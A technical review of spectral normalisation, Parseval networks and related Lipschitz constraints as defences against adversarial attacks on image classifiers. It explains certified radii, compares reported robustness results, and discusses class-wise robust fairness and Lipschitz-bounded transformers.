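# Spectral normalisation as a defence against adversarial examples, and its use for fairer robustness across classes

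## Background: adversarial examples, spectral norms and accuracy by class

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Usually it is an image that looks unchanged to a person but that the classifier assigns to a different class. Spectral normalisation is one defence that researchers have tried. It rescales the weights of each layer of a neural network so that the layer cannot stretch its input by more than a chosen factor, in the hope that a small change to the image will then cause only a small change in the output. Researchers have since also used the spectral norm, on which this rescaling is based, in work on robust fairness, which tries to protect the classes that an attacker can fool most easily. Fairness here means evenness across a classifier's classes, such as cats and lorries, not across demographic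 groups.

### Attacks, budgets and adversarial training

An image classifier takes a list x of d pixel values, returns one score per class, f(x), and predicts the class with the highest score. An attacker adds a perturbation δ whose size may not exceed a budget ε, and succeeds if the classifier mislabels x + δ. A norm measures the size of δ. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an l-infinity budget lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to ε.

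A perturbation that moves all d values by ε has l2 length ε√d. A 32 by 32 colour image has d = 3,072 values, so the common l-infinity budget of 8/255 (with pixel values from 0 to 1) allows l2 lengths up to about 1.74. The conversion matters because spectral norms are based on Euclidean length and so lead to l2 guarantees, whereas much of the testing uses l-infinity attacks.

Most attacks use the gradient g of the training loss with respect to the image. A small perturbation δ changes the loss by about g · δ, and the δ of l2 length ε that raises this most is εg/‖g‖₂. Under an l-infinity budget, the best choice is ε times the sign of g, which changes every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method takes one such step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, whenever a step leaves the budget, moves the image back to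 the nearest point inside it. Other attacks, such as Carlini–Wagner (C&W), search for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. All of these are white-box attacks, in which the attacker can read the weights, whereas a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs.

A defence may appear to work only because the attack used to test it is weak. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, recall that Athalye and colleagues broke many of the defences accepted at one machine-learning conference in 2018 soon after the conference announced them. These defences often made gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, became the standard response to this problem. It runs two versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, a third white-box attack that looks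 for minimal perturbations, and a black-box attack based on random search. One of the PGD versions uses a loss that stays the same when all scores are scaled by the same factor, because very large scores can flatten the gradient of the ordinary loss and make a network look robust when it is not. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, because a stronger attack might cause more errors.

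The best-known defence, adversarial training, puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training picks weights that make the average loss small on the images as they are. Adversarial training solves

minimise, over the weights, the average over (x, y) of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y),

where y is the true class. Cranko, Kornblith and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness*, credit this objective to Goodfellow and colleagues and to Madry and colleagues, among others. Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network, so in practice a few PGD steps stand in for it. The method needs several extra gradient computations per training step, and it gives no guarantee against perturbations that the training attack missed. Both drawbacks made a cheap constraint on the weights attractive.

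### The spectral norm of a matrix

The spectral norm σ(W) of a matrix W is the most by which W can lengthen any vector, that is, the largest value of ‖Wv‖₂/‖v‖₂. It equals the largest singular value of W. Take the matrix

W = [2 1; 1 2],

with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), three times as long, and (1, −1) to (1, −1), no longer than before. Those two directions are at right angles, every other vector is a mixture of them, and so no vector grows by more than a factor of 3. The singular values are 3 and 1, and σ(W) = 3.

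For a layer with thousands of inputs, an exact calculation at every training step would take too long. Power iteration gives a quick estimate. It starts with a random vector v of length 1. Each round computes Wv, multiplies the result by the transpose of W, and rescales it to length 1 to give the new v. The two multiplications scale v's component along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the direction with the largest value soon dominates and ‖Wv‖₂ approaches σ(W). With the matrix above and a start at (1, 0), the estimates are 2.24, 2.98 and 3.00. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the error after T rounds as on the order of (σ₂/σ₁)^T, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the largest and second-largest singular values, so convergence is slow when the two are nearly equal.

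In training, one round per weight update is usually enough. The weights move only a little between updates, and the vector v from the last update is already close to the right direction. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, worked this way and found a single round adequate. (That covers dense layers; for a convolution the right matrix is the far larger one that represents the whole sliding operation.)

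Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, because W cannot stretch a vector of length 1 by more than σ(W). A slightly low estimate does little harm in training, but a proof of robustness needs an upper bound. Tsuzuku and colleagues add an error term to get an upper bound that holds with a known probability. They show that running 128 random starts together and keeping the largest bound brings the chance of failure below one in a trillion.

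### From layers to the whole network

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of change in its output to change in its input. Consider a network with two layers, f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. For two inputs x and x′ the bias b₂ cancels from the difference, and the second layer stretches what remains by at most σ(W₂). ReLU cannot move two numbers further apart than they were, so it is 1-Lipschitz and drops out. Then b₁ cancels too, and the first layer contributes at most σ(W₁):

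‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ ≤ σ(W₂) · ‖W₁x − W₁x′‖₂ ≤ σ(W₂) · σ(W₁) · ‖x − x′‖₂.

The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers with 1-Lipschitz activations is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms. For two layers with norms 3 and 2, it is at most 6.

A skip connection adds a block's input to its output, so the Lipschitz constant of the two together is at most 1 plus that of the block. Some popular activations have constants slightly above 1 (Luo and colleagues give about 1.13 for GELU), so each such layer multiplies the product by an extra factor.

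The bound can be very loose. Suppose W₁ triples the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, while W₂ leaves the first alone and doubles the second. The spectral norms are 3 and 2, so the bound is 6, but the two layers together stretch no input by more than a factor of 3 because they stretch different directions. The bound is exact only when each layer's most-stretched output lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most, and ReLU lets it through. Tsuzuku and colleagues found that, in an ordinarily trained network, the bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find by searching. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so large networks have to be analysed with loose bounds or with estimates that come with no guarantee.

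A local Lipschitz constant, which covers only the neighbourhood of one input, is often much smaller than the global one. Yoshida and Miyato derive the product bound from the local constant. Near a given image, each ReLU is either on or off, so the network acts as a single matrix, the product of the weight matrices with some rows set to zero. The spectral norm of this matrix is the local constant, which is also at most the product of the layers' spectral norms. Limiting the layers' norms therefore limits the slope everywhere, including in regions of input space that contain no images.

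### The certified radius, and what rescaling does to it

A bound on the Lipschitz constant turns into a guarantee once it meets the margin, the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. Let t be the true class, j any other class, and L an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. A perturbation δ moves the vector of scores by at most L‖δ‖₂. The gap between scores t and j shrinks fastest when the first falls and the second rises by the same amount. If each moves by a, the score vector has moved by √2·a while the gap has closed by 2a, so the gap closes by at most √2 times the distance moved, or √2·L‖δ‖₂. This holds for every j. No perturbation shorter than

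r = margin / (√2 · L)

can therefore change the prediction. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove this in full, and r is the certified radius. With layer norms of 3 and 2, L is at most 6, and an image with a margin of 1.2 has a certified radius of 1.2/(1.414 × 6), or about 0.14.

The guarantee is for l2 perturbations and is much weaker for l-infinity perturbations, because an l2 radius of r covers an l-infinity radius of only r/√d, where d is the input dimension. Tsuzuku and colleagues certified a median l2 radius of 1.02 on a small network, which corresponds to 0.036 in l-infinity. Kolter and Wong had already certified an l-infinity radius of 0.1 for more than 94% of examples with the same architecture, using a method that works in l-infinity directly but needs far more computation.

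Rescaling a network's weights can lower L without enlarging the radius. Suppose the two-layer network above has no biases, and we divide its first weight matrix by 3 and its second by 2. Each layer then has spectral norm 1, so L is at most 1. But scaling a ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor, so every score is one sixth of what it was. The margin falls from 1.2 to 0.2, and the radius is 0.2/1.414, still about 0.14. The network gives every image the same label as before, so its clean accuracy is unchanged and the same perturbations fool it.

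Robustness therefore depends on the ratio of margin to L, which normalising the weights of a finished network does not change. Limiting the norms can help only through its effect on training. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, depends on the scale of the scores: with two classes it is 0.26 at a margin of 1.2 and 0.60 at a margin of 0.2. An unconstrained network can lower its loss by inflating its weights, which does not make it more robust. Holding the norms at 1 prevents this, so training must instead find features that separate the classes further per unit of distance in the image, and only experiments can show whether it does.

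### Hard limits and penalties

Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, introduced the hard limit. A generative adversarial network trains two networks against each other, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. The word "adversarial" there has nothing to do with attacks on inputs. Training tends to break down when the discriminator's slope grows without bound, and the remedy was to replace each of its weight matrices, at every step, by

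W / σ(W),

so that each layer has a spectral norm of exactly 1 and the whole discriminator is 1-Lipschitz. Our 2 by 2 matrix becomes [2/3 1/3; 1/3 2/3], with singular values 1 and 1/3. Division by a single number shrinks all directions alike and keeps the proportions between them. Milder variants divide only when the norm exceeds a chosen cap, and some set the cap above 1.

A year earlier Yoshida and Miyato had proposed a penalty instead. Spectral norm regularisation adds to the training loss the term

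(λ/2) · (σ(W₁)² + … + σ(W_n)²),

where n is the number of layers and λ sets the strength. This pushes the norms down without fixing where they end up; if the data reward a large norm strongly enough, the norm stays large. The gradient of the penalty acts only on the top singular direction of each matrix. For the matrix [2 1; 1 2], a push along that gradient would lower the 3 and leave the 1 alone. Weight decay, the standard penalty on the sum of all squared weights, would shrink both.

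Unlike the penalty, normalisation also has an effect that depends on the training images. Miyato and colleagues show that it adds a term to the gradient for W along the top singular direction, and that the size of this term depends on the current batch.

Yoshida and Miyato aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary test images, and the penalty did reasonably well. For a VGG network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, clean accuracy was 90.4% with the penalty and 89.8% without regularisation when each update used 64 images. With 4,096 images per update, the figures were 88.5% and 85.8%. Weight decay gave slightly higher accuracy than the penalty in two of the eight settings they tried. These figures do not measure robustness under attack.

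Cranko and colleagues link spectral norm penalties to adversarial training. If the loss is Lipschitz in the scores, with constant Λ, then a perturbation of length ε can raise it by at most ε · Λ · L. The worst-case loss that adversarial training tries to lower is therefore at most the clean loss plus ε · Λ times the product of the layer norms. For a network with n layers, that product is at most the average of the layer norms each raised to the power n. With two layers, this gives exactly the penalty of Yoshida and Miyato, with λ equal to ε · Λ. With more layers, the power is n instead of their 2. The argument explains why such a penalty might work, but any looseness in the product bound carries over to it. When the bound is 40 times too high, training can lower it a great deal without making the network any flatter around the images that matter.

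An early experiment by Tsuzuku and colleagues suggests that constraining the norms alone may do little for robustness. They trained a 16-layer wide residual network in four ways on SVHN, a set of digits from photographs of house numbers. Parseval networks push all the singular values of each weight matrix towards 1. Lipschitz-margin training (LMT), their own method, acts on the ratio directly. During training it adds √2 · c · L to the score of every wrong class, so the loss becomes small only for images whose certified radius exceeds a chosen c. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean images and under a C&W attack at three l2 sizes.

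| Size of attack | LMT | Spectral norm regularisation | Weight decay | Parseval network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (clean) | 96.38 | 98.27 | 98.31 | 98.30 |
| 0.2 | 86.90 | 73.66 | 72.38 | 71.35 |
| 0.5 | 55.11 | 20.35 | 20.98 | 17.92 |
| 1.0 | 17.69 | 1.39 | 2.02 | 0.94 |

Penalising the spectral norm did about as well as weight decay, which isn't designed to limit it. LMT more than doubled robust accuracy at size 0.5 and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. Tsuzuku and colleagues say this is because LMT enlarges margins and counts batch normalisation as part of L. Batch normalisation rescales each layer's output to a learned size, so if a penalty halves the weights, the next batch normalisation step doubles the result back. LMT differs from the other methods on both points, so we can't tell from this experiment how much each contributed. The attack was weak by later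 standards, with 100 iterations and no random restarts, and AutoAttack might well have lowered every figure in the last three rows.

### Accuracy by class, and a second matrix

Average accuracy can hide large differences between classes. If ten classes are equally common, and robust accuracy is 55% for nine of them and 15% for the tenth, the average is 51%. Robust fairness is usually measured by worst-class accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy, clean or robust, of any class (here 15%). A method can raise the average without improving the worst class, or improve the worst class while lowering accuracy somewhat on the others. The class with the lowest clean accuracy may not be the one with the lowest robust accuracy. Adversarially trained classifiers tend to have wide gaps in accuracy between classes, partly because some classes look alike.

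A confusion matrix records how often a network mistakes each class for another. In the form used here, columns stand for true classes and rows for predicted ones. Each entry off the diagonal is the share of the true class that the network mistakes for the class in that row, and the diagonal holds zeros, so each column adds up to that class's error rate. If a network under attack labels 30% of cat images as dogs and 10% as frogs, and gets the rest right, the cat column contains 0.30 and 0.10, and robust accuracy for cats is 60%.

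This table is also a matrix, so it has a spectral norm, which the confusion-matrix penalty, a training term for robust fairness, is meant to lower. This report therefore covers methods that control the spectral norms of two different matrices, which are easy to mix up. A weight matrix acts on images or on a layer's internal features, and its spectral norm limits how much a perturbation can grow in that layer. The confusion matrix has one row and one column per class and summarises mistakes the network has already made. Neither norm determines the other. In the rescaling example, the layers' spectral norms fell from 3 and 2 to 1 and 1 while every prediction stayed the same, so the confusion matrix for any given set of images, clean or perturbed, did not change.

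## Constraining layers without adversarial training

Some researchers have tried to avoid the extra computation of adversarial training by controlling the norms of the weight matrices while training on unaltered images. Parseval networks, from 2017, constrain every hidden layer. A regulariser from 2024 penalises every layer except the last, because in many applications people later replace that layer with a newly trained one.

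### How Parseval networks keep every layer near 1

In *Parseval Networks*, Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) aimed to keep the Lipschitz constant of each hidden layer at or below 1, so that the product of the constants could not grow with depth. Ordinary weight decay on the last layer then limits the constant of the whole network. Their method keeps the rows of each weight matrix nearly orthonormal (each of length 1 and at right angles to the others). A matrix with orthonormal rows has all its singular values equal to 1, so the method doesn't need to estimate the largest. The name comes from the mathematical term for such a matrix, a Parseval tight frame.

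A small correction follows each ordinary training step:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW,

where Wᵀ is the transpose of W and β is a small step size. This is one gradient step on a penalty for the distance between WWᵀ and the identity matrix. It keeps the singular directions of W and changes each singular value s to (1 + β)s − βs³. A value of 1 stays where it is, larger values shrink, and smaller ones grow unless they are zero. With β = 0.0003, the setting for CIFAR-10, the matrix [2 1; 1 2] keeps its singular value of 1, while its 3 falls to 2.993. That is a tiny change, but training repeats it nearly 80,000 times.

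The simplest version of Björck orthogonalisation, an older method that Luo and colleagues describe, repeats the Parseval update with β = 1/2 until the matrix is orthogonal. Cisse and colleagues take only one small step at a time because full orthogonalisation would take a lot of computation and could move the weights far from the values just reached by minimising the training loss. For large fully connected layers, they save more time by correcting a random 30% of the rows at each step.

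A 3 by 3 convolution uses most pixels nine times, once for each position in the filter, so it can increase the norm of its input by a factor of up to √9 = 3 even when its weight matrix has orthonormal rows. Parseval networks divide the layer's output by this factor to compensate.

Skip connections could still make the network's Lipschitz constant large, even when each layer is constrained. If a block has Lipschitz constant 1, adding its output to its input gives a constant of up to 2, and twelve such blocks in a row allow a factor of 4,096. Parseval networks therefore replace the sum with a weighted average, a·x + b·block(x), where a and b are nonnegative and add up to 1. The constant is then at most a + b = 1. Training adjusts a and b, and each step ends by moving them to the nearest pair that meets both conditions.

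As intended, the update kept the singular values tightly clustered around 1 in a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, whereas ordinary training spread them widely.

### The results reported in 2017

Cisse and colleagues tested wide residual networks with the fast gradient sign method and reported the length of each perturbation relative to that of the image. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10. For the adversarially trained networks, one-step adversarial examples replaced half of each training batch.

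| Relative length of perturbation | Ordinary training | Parseval | Adversarial training | Parseval and adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (clean) | 95.63 | 96.28 | 95.49 | 96.08 |
| 0.3% | 90.16 | 93.03 | 91.17 | 92.51 |
| 0.6% | 85.97 | 90.40 | 88.90 | 90.05 |
| 1.0% | 76.62 | 81.76 | 86.75 | 86.89 |
| 2.2% | 67.21 | 69.10 | 84.87 | 84.53 |

The Parseval constraint did not reduce clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. It raised clean accuracy by about a point on CIFAR-100 and lowered it by a quarter of a point on SVHN. Parseval networks beat adversarial training against the smallest perturbations, but at the largest size they gained less than 2 points over ordinary training, while adversarial training gained almost 18. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100, where accuracy at the largest size was 34.49% with ordinary training, 41.19% for the Parseval network and 51.78% with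 adversarial training. Combining the Parseval constraint with adversarial training there gave 39.56%, worse than either alone.

Without the weighted averages, Parseval networks were less robust than the unconstrained network at the largest attack size. With orthonormal rows but ordinary skip connections, they scored 61.38% on CIFAR-10, nearly 6 points lower.

The two methods also seem to produce robustness differently. Cisse and colleagues measured the share of dimensions needed to capture 99% of the variation in the activations of a fully connected network's fourth layer. It was about 0.5% after ordinary training, 0.4% after adversarial training and 56% in the Parseval network.

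The attack was very weak by current standards because it took only one step, and several smaller steps can fool a network that withstands a single larger one. It was also small. A relative length of 2.2% means changing each pixel value by about 3/255 in an image whose values are typically around 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the 8/255 that later became customary. The figures for the adversarially trained networks are probably also too high, because those networks had trained on the kind of attack used to test them. Cisse and colleagues did not adapt the attack to their defence. Their constraint limits growth in Euclidean length, whereas the attack had an l-infinity budget.

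### Later tests of Parseval networks

The SVHN experiment by Tsuzuku and colleagues used the same network design as the 2017 paper, so the results can be roughly compared. In the 2017 tests on SVHN, the largest perturbation had an l2 length of around 0.6, and the Parseval network still classified 88.47% of images correctly. Under the C&W attack that Tsuzuku and colleagues used, accuracy at length 0.5 was 17.92%. Part of the gap arises because an l2 attack can concentrate its changes on the pixels that matter most, while the fast gradient sign method changes every pixel equally. Even so, the drop is so large that the 2017 figures are a poor guide to how the network would fare against a determined attacker. Ordinary networks dropped just as far, so the Parseval network's small advantage also disappeared.

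*Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness* (2020) compared Parseval networks with a kernel method, which classifies an image by its similarity to reference images and was trained under a limit on its Lipschitz constant. The paper used a stronger attack, PGD with 100 steps from a random start. The kernel method was more accurate and more robust on all three datasets, under both l2 and l-infinity attacks. Parseval networks became much more robust when MaxMin replaced ReLU. MaxMin sorts activations in pairs and discards nothing, whereas ReLU can shrink differences that an orthonormal layer preserves.

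*Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) compared four defences, including Parseval training and PGD adversarial training. Only Parseval training raised clean accuracy, but methods that aim at robustness within a limited distance of the training images did better under attack.

Constrained networks do better when the loss also rewards a large margin. In *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) used a hinge loss, which penalises any image whose margin falls short of a set value. They made that value proportional to the Lipschitz constant, so allowing a constant of 1,000 did not make the constraint lax. Under PGD attacks with 200 iterations and random restarts, these networks were more robust at large perturbations than PGD-trained networks of the same architecture, although they had seen no adversarial examples in training. The comparison somewhat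 favours the constrained networks, since PGD training needs large networks and, as Anil, Lucas and Grosse acknowledge, a larger PGD-trained network would have done better. Like Lipschitz-margin training, the method works on the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant, so its success is not evidence for norm control alone. Certified 1-Lipschitz networks also combine a Lipschitz constraint with a loss that rewards a large margin.

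### Penalising the representation but not the readout

Many image classifiers now consist of two parts that different people train at different times. The first part, the representation, turns an image into a list of features. The second, the readout, is a single linear layer that turns the features into class scores. In transfer learning, someone trains a network on one task, keeps the representation and trains a new readout for another task. Self-supervised learning is similar, but the first stage uses no labels. Standard adversarial training needs class scores to attack, so it does not suit a first stage that has no final readout.

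Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, look for a penalty that makes the representation itself robust. Write Φ(x) for the features of an image x and w_c for the readout weights of class c, and ignore biases. The score of the true class c exceeds that of another class k by (w_c − w_k) · Φ(x). In the space of features, the boundary between the two classes is flat, and Φ(x) lies at a distance of (w_c − w_k) · Φ(x) / ‖w_c − w_k‖₂ from it. A perturbation δ can move the features by at most S‖δ‖₂, where S is the steepest slope of Φ in the neighbourhood of x. Any perturbation that turns c into k must therefore satisfy

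‖δ‖₂ ≥ (w_c − w_k) · Φ(x) / (‖w_c − w_k‖₂ · S).

Doubling all the readout weights doubles both the numerator and the denominator of this fraction, so shrinking the readout does not improve the bound. A penalty on the readout would also be lost when someone replaces the layer. That leaves S as the quantity to control during the first stage.

Computing S exactly would be too slow, so Yang and colleagues simplify in stages. They take the slope at x itself instead of the steepest slope nearby, bound it by the product of the hidden layers' spectral norms, and replace the product of squares by a sum. The training loss becomes

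ordinary loss + (γ/2) · (σ(W₁)² + … + σ(W_{n−1})²),

which is the Yoshida–Miyato penalty without its term for the last layer, and with γ instead of λ for the strength. For convolutions, the penalty uses the norm of the whole sliding operation. It is cheap to run: in the experiments with deep networks, Yang and colleagues switched it on only for the last 10 to 33% of training and updated the estimate of the top singular direction once every 24 updates or more.

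Here too, training can lower the penalty by rescaling. It can shrink every feature by the same factor, which leaves the bound unchanged, and restore the scores with a larger readout. Yang and colleagues note that a readout can compensate in this way, and in their smallest experiment the readout weights did grow while the penalty constrained the hidden layer.

Yang and colleagues measured robustness directly with the Tangent Attack, a black-box method that uses only predicted labels. It starts from a noisy copy of the image that the network mislabels, then repeatedly halves the gap between the two to find a point on the decision boundary. It estimates the boundary's direction from the labels of nearby points and uses that estimate to find a boundary point closer to the image. After 40 rounds, the remaining l2 distance is an upper estimate of the smallest perturbation that makes the network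 mislabel the image. Because the attack uses no gradients, a defence can't defeat it just by flattening them. But Yang and colleagues did not adapt the attack to their penalty, and they did not run a white-box attack, which might have found shorter perturbations.

They started with a toy problem of four points at the corners of a square and a network with eight hidden units. At equal strength, the all-layer penalty mostly shrank the readout and barely moved the decision boundary, whereas the representation penalty widened the margin. They then trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Both penalties slightly lowered clean accuracy, but the representation penalty lowered it less and increased the average distance to an adversarial example more. When they discarded the readout and fitted a new one, the representation penalty no longer lowered clean accuracy,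 and its network was still the most robust.

The representation penalty's advantage over the all-layer penalty was much smaller in a deep network. For a ResNet18, a residual network with 18 layers, trained on CIFAR-10, both penalties raised clean accuracy and average distance to the decision boundary by similar amounts. This is expected because leaving out the readout removes one of two terms in the MNIST network but only one of many in a ResNet18. Yang and colleagues also counted how many of 1,000 test images had a distance above each of 15 thresholds, which is close to measuring robust accuracy at 15 budgets. The representation penalty gave the highest count at every threshold. Most of the gain came from images that had been close to the decision boundary. That might help the weakest class if its images tend to lie there, but neither this experiment nor the 2017 tests of Parseval networks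 gave accuracy by class.

Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with Barlow Twins, a self-supervised method that teaches a network to give similar features to two distorted versions of the same image. Clean accuracy and average distance rose only slightly, which they call the more important limitation of their method.

Transfer learning gave the clearest gains. A ResNet50 was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 by training a new readout and slightly adjusting the other layers. All versions reached about 96% clean accuracy, but the average distance over 500 test images was substantially larger when the penalty was applied during ImageNet training. Applying a penalty during fine-tuning usually reduced the distance, and the most robust network had the penalty only in the first stage. The pattern was similar on datasets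 of dog breeds, flowers and indoor scenes.

Both designs can constrain norms with little or no loss of clean accuracy, and sometimes with a gain. Their robustness is harder to compare because the 2017 tests measured accuracy under a one-step attack, while the 2024 tests mainly measured distances under a black-box attack. Yang and colleagues left a comparison with adversarially trained networks to future work, so their results do not show whether the penalty could replace adversarial training.

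### A newer optimiser, and transformers

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) controls weight norms while training with Muon, a recent optimiser whose updates have a small, known spectral norm. Because this limits how much each update can add to a matrix's norm, the method can remove just enough afterwards. Its spectral soft cap replaces each singular value s with s − αs³, then applies s + αs³ to the result. For small values the two cubic terms almost cancel, so those values hardly change, while values near the cap shrink enough that the next update does not push them past it. Unlike the Parseval update and spectral normalisation, the soft cap acts mainly on the singular values that are too large.

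They compared two small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, both with about 45% clean accuracy. One used Muon and the soft cap and had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2. The other used the standard optimiser AdamW with weight decay and had a bound of 7,618.8. These bounds use root-mean-square size; in Euclidean length they are about 0.87 and 435. Under l2 attacks of increasing size on 2,000 test images, the constrained network lost accuracy more slowly. It was less confident on clean images, but its confidence also fell more slowly as the attacks grew.

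This is better evidence for norm control than a low bound alone, which rescaling could produce. But the two networks differed in optimiser as well as constraint, so the soft cap may not account for all of the improvement. There was no adversarially trained baseline, and 45% is less than half the clean accuracy that wide residual networks reached on the same images in 2017.

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, are harder to constrain. In self-attention, each token (a word or part of a word) has a query vector and a key vector, and the dot products between queries and keys determine how much the tokens influence each other. Both vectors depend on the input, so the slope of attention grows without limit as the inputs grow, and no global Lipschitz constant exists. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) adds that a robust transformer must be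 stable when the surrounding context changes, not only when the token itself does.

Newhouse and colleagues change the architecture to avoid this problem. They divide the dot products by the vectors' dimension d instead of the usual √d, which makes attention 1-Lipschitz if its inputs have size at most 1. They also replace each skip connection with a weighted average, as Parseval networks do, but fix the weights at (N − 1)/N for the input and 1/N for the block, where N is the number of layers.

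A small transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 correctly predicted 60% of held-out tokens in Shakespeare's text. A larger transformer, with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10, predicted only 21.2% of tokens from web text, against 39.4% for the unconstrained baseline. Allowing each layer's norm to reach 8 raised accuracy to 36.5%, but also raised the bound to 10¹¹⁰. With norms up to 16 and four times as much training text, the constrained network matched the baseline, but its bound was 10²⁶⁴.

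A bound of that size guarantees nothing, but it is probably large more because the bound is loose than because the network is sensitive. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the constrained transformer was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, so the network was far from the worst case the bound allows. However, small activations do not show that a network resists attack, and Newhouse and colleagues tested attacks on the small image classifiers, not the transformers.

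## Adding spectral normalisation to adversarial training

A network can combine norm control with adversarial training. In the 2017 tests of Parseval networks, the combination made little difference on CIFAR-10 and did worse than adversarial training alone on CIFAR-100. Adversarially trained networks resist attacks on their training images far better than attacks on new images. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, tried the combination because capping the layers' spectral norms might narrow that gap.

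### Overfitting to the training attacks

Their main example is a small version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, with two convolutional layers. After ordinary training on CIFAR-10, it correctly classified all the training images and 79% of the test images. After adversarial training with 15-step PGD, it correctly classified 99% of attacked training images but only 50% of attacked test images, so the gap between training and test accuracy grew from 21 points to 49. Schmidt and colleagues had reported the same pattern earlier in 2018.

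A network that already withstands nearly every attack on its training images has little left to learn from them. Improving its performance on new images requires preventing it from memorising the training set.

Farnia and colleagues tested how much networks memorise by replacing the true labels of CIFAR-10 with random ones, which leaves no general pattern to learn. AlexNet still fitted the random labels, and adversarial training only slightly delayed this. A suitable cap on the spectral norms made the random labels hard to fit, while test accuracy on the true labels stayed the same or improved.

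### A bound on robust test error

The theory starts from the adversarial margin loss, which is the share of inputs whose margin is θ or less after the attack. At θ = 0, this is the share of inputs that the model misclassifies under attack, or one minus robust accuracy. A positive θ is stricter because it also counts attacked images that the model classifies correctly, but by a margin of θ or less. Farnia and colleagues bound the loss at θ = 0 on new images by the loss at a positive θ on the training images, plus a term for the gap between the two.

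The proof uses PAC-Bayes, a framework that relates the gap to how precisely the weights need to be set. If adding random noise to every weight of a trained network hardly changes its scores, many nearby settings of the weights would have worked equally well, so the network can't be storing much detail about individual training images. The next step in the proof is to find the largest noise that, at least half the time, changes no score by more than θ/4 on any input. The gap term is roughly the size of the weights divided by the size of this noise, so a network that tolerates more noise gets a tighter bound.

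On clean images, noise in one layer passes through the later layers to the scores, and can grow by a factor of up to the product of those layers' norms. Under attack, noise in the weights also changes the perturbation, because the attacker computes it from the weights. In the l2 version of the fast gradient method, the perturbation is εg/‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. If g has length at least κ, a change of size Δ in g moves the perturbation by at most 2εΔ/κ.

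Two of the theorem's assumptions come from this step. The gradient must have length at least κ everywhere near the data, because a tiny change can completely alter the direction of a very small gradient. The activations must also be smooth, so that the gradient changes gradually. ELU and tanh are smooth enough, but ReLU is not because its slope jumps from 0 to 1.

Take a network with n layers of width h and m training images, each of length at most B. Leaving out a smaller term, which depends on the confidence level and on how unequal the layers' norms are, the bound is

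robust test error ≤ training margin loss at θ + C · √( (B + ε)² · n² · h · log(nh) · Φ / (θ² · m) ),

where C is a constant and Φ is the capacity term

Φ = [P · (1 + (ε/κ) · P · S)]² · F.

P is the product of the layers' spectral norms. S is the sum of the partial products, σ(W₁) + σ(W₁)σ(W₂) + … + P. F is the sum over the layers of ‖Wᵢ‖_F² / σ(Wᵢ)², where ‖Wᵢ‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries of Wᵢ.

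F measures roughly how many directions each layer stretches strongly. For the matrix [2 1; 1 2], with singular values 3 and 1, the ratio is (9 + 1)/9, or about 1.1, and it would be 2 if the singular values were equal. Spectral normalisation changes P and S but not F, because dividing a matrix by a number does not change this ratio. Parseval training, which pushes all singular values towards 1, makes F about as large as it can be. The product P · S limits how fast the loss gradient can change, so the factor with ε/κ accounts for the attack's dependence on the weights. When ε = 0, that factor disappears and Φ is P² · F, as in the bound for clean images.

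The attack makes the bound much more sensitive to the norms. In the two-layer example with norms 3 and 2, P is 6 and S is 3 + 6 = 9. If ε/κ is 1, the square bracket equals 6 × (1 + 54) = 330. Reducing both norms to 1 makes P equal 1, S equal 2 and the bracket equal 3. The gap term therefore falls by a factor of 110, compared with 6 without an attack. In a deep network whose layers all have the same norm above 1, the gap term grows roughly as P without an attack and as P³ with an attack.

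Farnia and colleagues conclude that the gap vanishes when the spectral norms are small enough. The second term in the bound does vanish, but a network with very small norms also has very small scores, so its margins fall below θ and the training loss in the first term rises to 1.

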